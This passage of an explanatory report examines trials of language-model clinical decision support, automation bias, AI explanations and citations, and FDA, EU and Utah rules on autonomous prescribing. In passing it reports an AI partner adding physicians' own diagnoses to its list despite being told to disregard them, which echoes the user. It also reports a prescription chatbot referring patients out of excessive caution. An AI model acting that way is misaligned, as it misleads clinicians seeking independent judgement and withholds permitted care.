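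$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{AI} + u_{\text{clinic}} + v_{\text{officer}}$$

Here $p$ is a patient's probability of treatment failure, and AI is 1 if the officer had the tool and 0 if not. The terms $u$ and $v$ let each clinic and each officer have a failure rate above or below average. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the tool's effect after accounting for these differences, and $e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds ratio of 0.77. The officer term matters too, since one busy officer with many failures can change the crude percentages a great deal. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many failures each clinic had, so the uneven spread is only the most likely explanation for the reversal.

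The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the tool works. NPR reports it as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the AI group had more failures and the confidence interval is consistent with no effect. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

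The trial may also have underestimated the effect. The earlier study in the same network of clinics had ended only four days before this one began, so some officers in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult and kept some of what they had learned. GPT-4o was also well behind the leading models by the time the results appeared.

As in the first study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so the panel was partly rating the program's text. When the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell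 by about 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the model's advice as follows:

| Rating | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

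The alerts were sound in 918 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases.

Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices were responses to sound advice. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified cases. By the panel's standard, the typical mistake was to follow only part of good advice. This under-reliance was probably a much bigger problem than over-reliance, because only 42 alerts were unsafe.

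But the panel wasn't in the room. An officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test, or seen that a child looked well. Alur and colleagues found that emergency physicians often had good reasons for decisions that looked arbitrary in the data. If the officers had similar reasons for some of their unexplained choices, the figure of 716 is too high.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk situations without a transparent justification. At Penda, every red alert came with a written justification, but officers completely followed fewer than a fifth of them.

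### Nigerian physicians who examined the same patients

A study in Kano, Nigeria, avoided relying on notes alone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers examine 660 patients and draft a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A clinic physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

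After reading the model's comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, but the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The comments also led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive.

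Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients judged that the share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points after revision. The clinic's physicians, rating plans for the same patients, saw a fall of only 3.6 points, which was not significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra care more. The academics may have been right, as they had more training, or the clinic's physicians may have known that these patients had other priorities. Either way, readers of notes can see a large improvement where somebody who has met the patient sees little, so the better notes at Penda are weak evidence of better care.

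Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5, to classify each recommendation by whether it would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Per 100 patients, the results were:

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's | 198 | 74 | 37% |
| Further from it | 132 | 44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |

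If the physician's plan is the right standard, the health workers followed good advice hardly more often than bad advice. One of them made a mistake in response to good advice. The model had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. The patient's test later turned out positive.

Some of the poor advice was due to incomplete notes. The researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the rest of the plan, and ran the model again. Its recommendations about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

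These health workers had less training than Penda's officers, and they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so the study was a harder test than Penda's. It was also artificial, because the health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans. But it tested more directly whether people filter a model's advice, and these health workers barely did.

### Why a written reason need not describe how the model decided

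A language model produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \text{notes}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{notes}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$, and "notes" includes the instructions. The calculation behind each piece involves billions of multiplications that nobody can read, much like those in an image network.

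Penda asks the model for a colour, then a reason. Suppose the model writes them in that order and, for one patient, "red" has a probability of 55% and "yellow" 45%. If it writes "red", the reason that follows is a likely continuation of a text that already contains that word, so it will describe something serious. If "yellow" had been slightly more probable, the model would have explained just as fluently why the concern was moderate. Neither reason would show that the choice was close. A written reason is only more output from the model, whereas SHAP values, whatever their faults, come from measuring how a model's output changes with its inputs.

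Developers can ask the model to write its reasoning before its answer, a method known as chain of thought. The answer then depends on the reasoning, because the model calculates each piece of text from the text before it. This can improve the answer, but the written reasoning may still leave out some of what influenced the answer.

A model's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer. When AI Consult's alert cited the baby's high heart rate, Njeri could confirm this in the record and listen to his heart. Whether the heart rate had really triggered the alert made no difference to the baby. A reason like this is useful if the clinician can check it and it would bear on the diagnosis if true.

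### Convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether physicians notice when a language model's advice is wrong. The 44 participants, in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

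Bihorac describes one of these cases, in which a woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The planted advice was that she had ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited an electrical test of her muscles. A physician who looked for that test in the case description would have found that it wasn't there.

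Physicians offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered accurate advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six recommendations were wrong, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's advice.

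The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the reasons given for them couldn't have been a record of how ChatGPT reached its diagnosis. The wrong advice still misled physicians. But every physician got advice, and none got a diagnosis without reasons, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes people accept wrong advice more readily, but found no study that had tested this directly.

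Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists correct the model's errors.

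Their other results make this doubtful. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, so some of the radiologists' gain came from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all versions of the output were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the brief version 30.6%. The harmful format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists went along with it in 63 to 80% of cases.

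Telling physicians when to be careful, without saying why, may work better than giving them reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, half of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light may work less well outside an experiment, where errors aren't planted, because different language models can make the same mistakes and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

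### A second opinion that repeats the first

A physician who asks a colleague for a second opinion may withhold their own so that the colleague thinks independently. Everett and colleagues show why this matters for language models too, although their trial found no significant difference in physicians' overall scores between getting the model's opinion before forming their own and getting it after.

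The 70 American physicians in the study diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. It gave its own analysis, then a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical websites, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly more than the physicians who used it.

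When the AI went second, it received the physician's three diagnoses along with the case. Although the researchers had told it to disregard them, its own list included all three in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when it went first. The evidence it listed for each diagnosis would consist of symptoms and test results, so a physician reading it couldn't tell that the AI had included the diagnosis partly because the physician had suggested it.

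A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation makes a similar mistake to the radiologists in Agarwal's study, who counted the same evidence twice. The same problem may affect AI Consult, since it reads the officer's diagnosis before commenting on it.

Written reasons did help in one exchange, because they let the physician catch an error that a probability alone would not have shown. The AI wrote that a patient had a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case mentioned none. The AI immediately corrected the error, citing the patient's temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the threshold for a fever.

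### Citations that seem to support the answer

Physicians can also check an answer by reading the sources it cites. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with a program called CORA. For each question about skin disease, CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, passes the ten most relevant extracts to a language model, and asks it for an answer and a list of the extracts it used. The model generates that list too, so the list doesn't prove that the answer came from those extracts.

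The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

To find out how well they used the advice, Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates. The first covers cases in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and gives the share in which the physician switched to the right answer:

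$$\text{Reliance on the AI} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

The second covers cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and gives the share in which the physician kept the right answer:

$$\text{Self-reliance} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

Perfect judgement would make both 100%. Somebody who always followed CORA would score 100% and 0%, and somebody who never did would score 0% and 100%. The physicians were clearly doing better than either. But the rates look very different once the cases are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

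| | Source seemed to support CORA | No source did | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, so they had largely stopped telling right answers from wrong ones. They saw support for 71% of the right answers in the table and 48% of the wrong ones, which means that apparent support was only weak evidence that an answer was right, but they treated it as strong evidence. A text can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often missed this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar finding by Umerenkov and colleagues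 that written explanations made physicians agree more with a model's diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

The title's emphasis on false reliance is a little misleading, though. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, physicians lost 17 correct answers by following CORA and missed 61 by not following it. If they had always accepted its answer, they would have been right in 171 of these cases instead of 141. This advantage depends on CORA being right about 87% of the time, as it was here on exam questions. With a less accurate program, or with real patients whose notes leave things out, physicians could easily lose more correct answers by following the program than they miss by not following it.

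The 35% is also based on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17 to 53%. The researchers did not control which answers had good sources, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. To separate the effect of the sources from this bias, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

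## Legal rules on human review, and systems allowed to act alone

CORA lists its sources so that physicians can check its answers. In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a program depends partly on whether clinicians can check its answers in this way.

### The American test for exempt software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Companies can sell such software without first showing the FDA that it works. The FDA issued its interpretation of the law in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current version. A program is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

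1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the program.

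The first criterion rules out every program that reads X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs or tissue slides, however good its explanations are. Mittmann's Gleason model would still be a device, even though a pathologist can check its reasons by eye. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so an exempt program may suggest follow-up tests because a report mentions small fractures, but a program that finds the fractures by analyzing the scan is a device. The Pittsburgh pneumonia models would pass this criterion, because they used chest X-ray findings that somebody had already recorded.

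The third criterion excludes software that advises patients directly. The FDA also interprets it as excluding software that gives one specific instruction instead of options. But in the 2026 revision, the agency says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

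Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours is not. A sepsis alert would probably be regulated as a device for the same reason.

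To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the program is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- in plain language, how the developers built the program, what data they used and how it performed in validation
- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data

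These are recommendations, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way. They don't include an interpretable model, SHAP values or any other particular kind of explanation. The FDA says it helps a clinician to see how the program applied its logic to the patient, but it also accepts machine learning as a method that developers can describe in general terms. An opaque model that uses only structured data might therefore qualify. Much of the list resembles what the TREWS users asked for, such as information on whether the patients in the validation study were like their own.

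A program that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and its maker usually has to get FDA authorization, which for higher-risk devices means submitting evidence. Clinicians don't have to be able to review the basis for a device's advice. The FDA authorized ArteraAI, for example, although no pathologist can check its risk estimates. American law therefore uses the clinician's review as a substitute for the FDA's own. This is reasonable only if clinicians who can review the basis for bad advice then reject it, and they often failed to do so in the experiments with biased models and planted errors.

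### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires transparency and oversight for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it is sold, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that in May 2026, after a long argument, lawmakers decided to keep medical devices in this category.

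Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system offers no explanations could probably comply by documenting its performance and limits well.

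Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, to a degree that suits the risk. The Act requires human approval of each decision only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must confirm the result. A human on the loop can therefore be enough for a medical device.

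Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had just taken a 20-hour course on AI. Article 26 requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per case.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which includes programs that triage emergency patients. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead. A patient whom a triage program placed low in the queue could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but a woman whose mammogram got a low score from an AI could not, at least under this article. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the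 decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital might explain that the program assigned low priority because of the patient's pulse and answers, and that a nurse agreed, but nobody would have to explain how the model's weights produced the result.

None of the duties in Articles 13 and 14 applies to medical devices yet. They were postponed by an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028, a year later than before, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For systems on the Annex III list, the date is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right to an explanation in Article 86 probably can't have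 much effect before then, even though they didn't postpone Article 86 itself.

Makers of medical devices that use AI already have to follow the EU's device regulations, and from 2028 they will also have to comply with the AI Act. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that lawmakers did not create a separate route for medical technology.

### A retinal test that needs no clinician

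In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program's output is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading centre, who had more detailed photographs and scans, determined who had the disease. These were the results for the 819 people whom the researchers could fully analyse:

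| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 90%. A specialist examines everybody who is referred, so the 65 false alarms take up time and cause worry but should not lead to treatment. Nobody checks the 581 negative results, and about 4% of those patients had the disease. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so most of the patients it missed have another chance to be diagnosed at the next annual test. The program can act alone fairly safely because it looks for one slowly progressing disease and can give only two kinds of advice.

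The main benefit is that more people get tested. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. If an eye doctor never misses the disease, the AI finds 87% of cases, and the people who attend are typical, usual care would detect 22% of cases and the AI 87%. In the trial, only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye doctor. At that rate, about 56% of cases (0.87 × 0.64) would be detected and seen by a specialist, which is still more than the 22% under usual care.

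### Prescriptions in Utah

A retinal test refers a patient to a doctor, while Utah is testing programs that prescribe drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can waive some of its own rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time while gathering evidence.

The first pilot, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Its chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in health, then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited it to 191 common drugs. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample.

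In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused to suspend it. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the concern was about the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, likewise objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

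At launch, the company's data showed its recommendations matching those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Agreement was lower in the first five months of the pilot:

| AI's recommendation | Share of requests | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | 69% |

Overall, the physicians agreed with the system on about 85% of requests. Most disagreements over referrals were about excessive caution, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first or a second physician found 97% of renewals appropriate. But a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved to see whether any were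 approved too easily. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions, for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The program can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and it has to turn away patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

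| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To advance, the program needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

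Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the acne program is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed and received the FDA's permission. It looks like a device under the FDA's criteria, since it analyses medical images and gives its output to patients. But the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against every low-risk device, so this alone doesn't show that the pilot breaks federal law.

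### What a review of 100 cases can reveal

Suppose that a program makes a harmful error in a share $p$ of cases, independently of one another, and that reviewers always recognize it. The chance that they see at least one error in $n$ cases is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| True error rate | 100 cases | 250 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

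If one acne patient in 1,000 would get a harmful prescription, there is a 90% chance that reviewers would find none in the first 100 cases. After 100 reviews without an error, they could rule out only error rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$. After 500 reviews without an error, they could rule out rates above 0.6%.

Reviewers also miss errors. If a physician notices only half of them, an error rate of up to about 6% is still plausible after 100 reviews that find no errors. With two physicians who each notice half, independently, the limit falls to about 4%. In practice, two physicians who look at the same photographs and answers will often miss the same things. For example, if a woman doesn't know she is pregnant, neither the program nor the physicians can tell from her questionnaire.

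The requirement of 95% agreement doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 3% of patients have a rash that looks like acne but needs a different treatment, and the program never recognizes it. If the program treats everybody else correctly, physicians will agree with it 97% of the time, and it will pass even though it was wrong about every patient with the rash.

Reviews also have to cover the right cases. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of its 191 drugs, so physicians might never have reviewed some of them. Utah now requires 250 for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

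Suppose that in the third stage of the acne pilot, the program issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful. The monthly sample has a 10% chance of including it, so a physician would take ten months on average to see such an error. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so the year-long pilot would be over by then. The physician who reviews side effects would probably hear sooner about a patient with a badly burned face, but might never hear about one whose cream did nothing.

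For acne creams, this may be good enough. Most mistakes would be mild and reversible, and nobody checks a new doctor's first thousand prescriptions either. The state says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is the right principle. But for a drug that can kill one patient in 1,000 if a program renews it wrongly, even 500 reviews that found no errors would be weak evidence of safety.

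It helps to test rare situations on purpose. Testing the program with 100 invented patients who report a pregnancy would reveal more about whether it turns such patients away than testing it with 500 ordinary ones, few of whom would be pregnant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has independent auditors test the safeguards this way, alongside the physicians' reviews.

### Who answers for the decision

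Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. In an October 2026 commentary summarized in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that clinicians are still needed to take responsibility for what happens next. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ from those in trials. A good doctor sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. They also think that clinicians who are accountable for the result and expect to see the patient again weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

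More accurate models would not refute this argument, because it isn't about accuracy. But Parsons and Rodman say ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. In Utah, every prescription from a pilot carries a licensed physician's name, but in the third stage of the acne pilot, that physician will not have seen about 90% of the prescriptions. The physician has a stake in those prescriptions but has not reasoned about them, so by this standard the ownership isn't real.

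If a prescription does harm, the named physician could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failure of somebody else's software. A defender of the pilot programs could reply that physicians set the software's rules in advance. Doctors already let nurses give vaccines under standing orders, and they are responsible for those orders without seeing each patient. The comparison is fair if the named physician can change the software's rules or stop it, but not if the company is only using the physician's licence.

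Courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical AI, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| AI's role in the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
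|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Same, but jurors learned that half of the AI's findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who overruled a correct AI faced more blame than those who had worked without one. Accepting a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in court. Liability therefore gives radiologists a reason to accept whatever the AI flags, even when their own judgement is better. Radiologists in the MASAI trial dismissed most of the program's strongest warnings, but American radiologists might be afraid to do the same. Parsons and Rodman claim that accountability makes clinicians weigh decisions well, but it can also make them defensive.

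Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, although the difference was statistically significant only for the brain bleed. The FDA wants developers to disclose validation results such as the false-alarm rate, so disclosure might protect clinicians who use their own judgement.

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), also found an advantage in following AI advice. In it, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed. If the AI had recommended standard care, they blamed the doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

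Another approach is to make the developer liable for errors. Since 2019, the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures and carry insurance, and the company behind IDx-DR does so. Utah's terms partly follow this approach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. Companies in the pilots must also carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, but patients keep the right to sue the physician too.

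In Europe, a 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. Injured people normally have to prove that a product was defective. If the product's technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and they can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. A maker that can't explain why its model made a harmful prediction may then find it hard to rebut the presumption. This gives developers a financial reason to understand their models' errors, whether or not they show clinicians an explanation.
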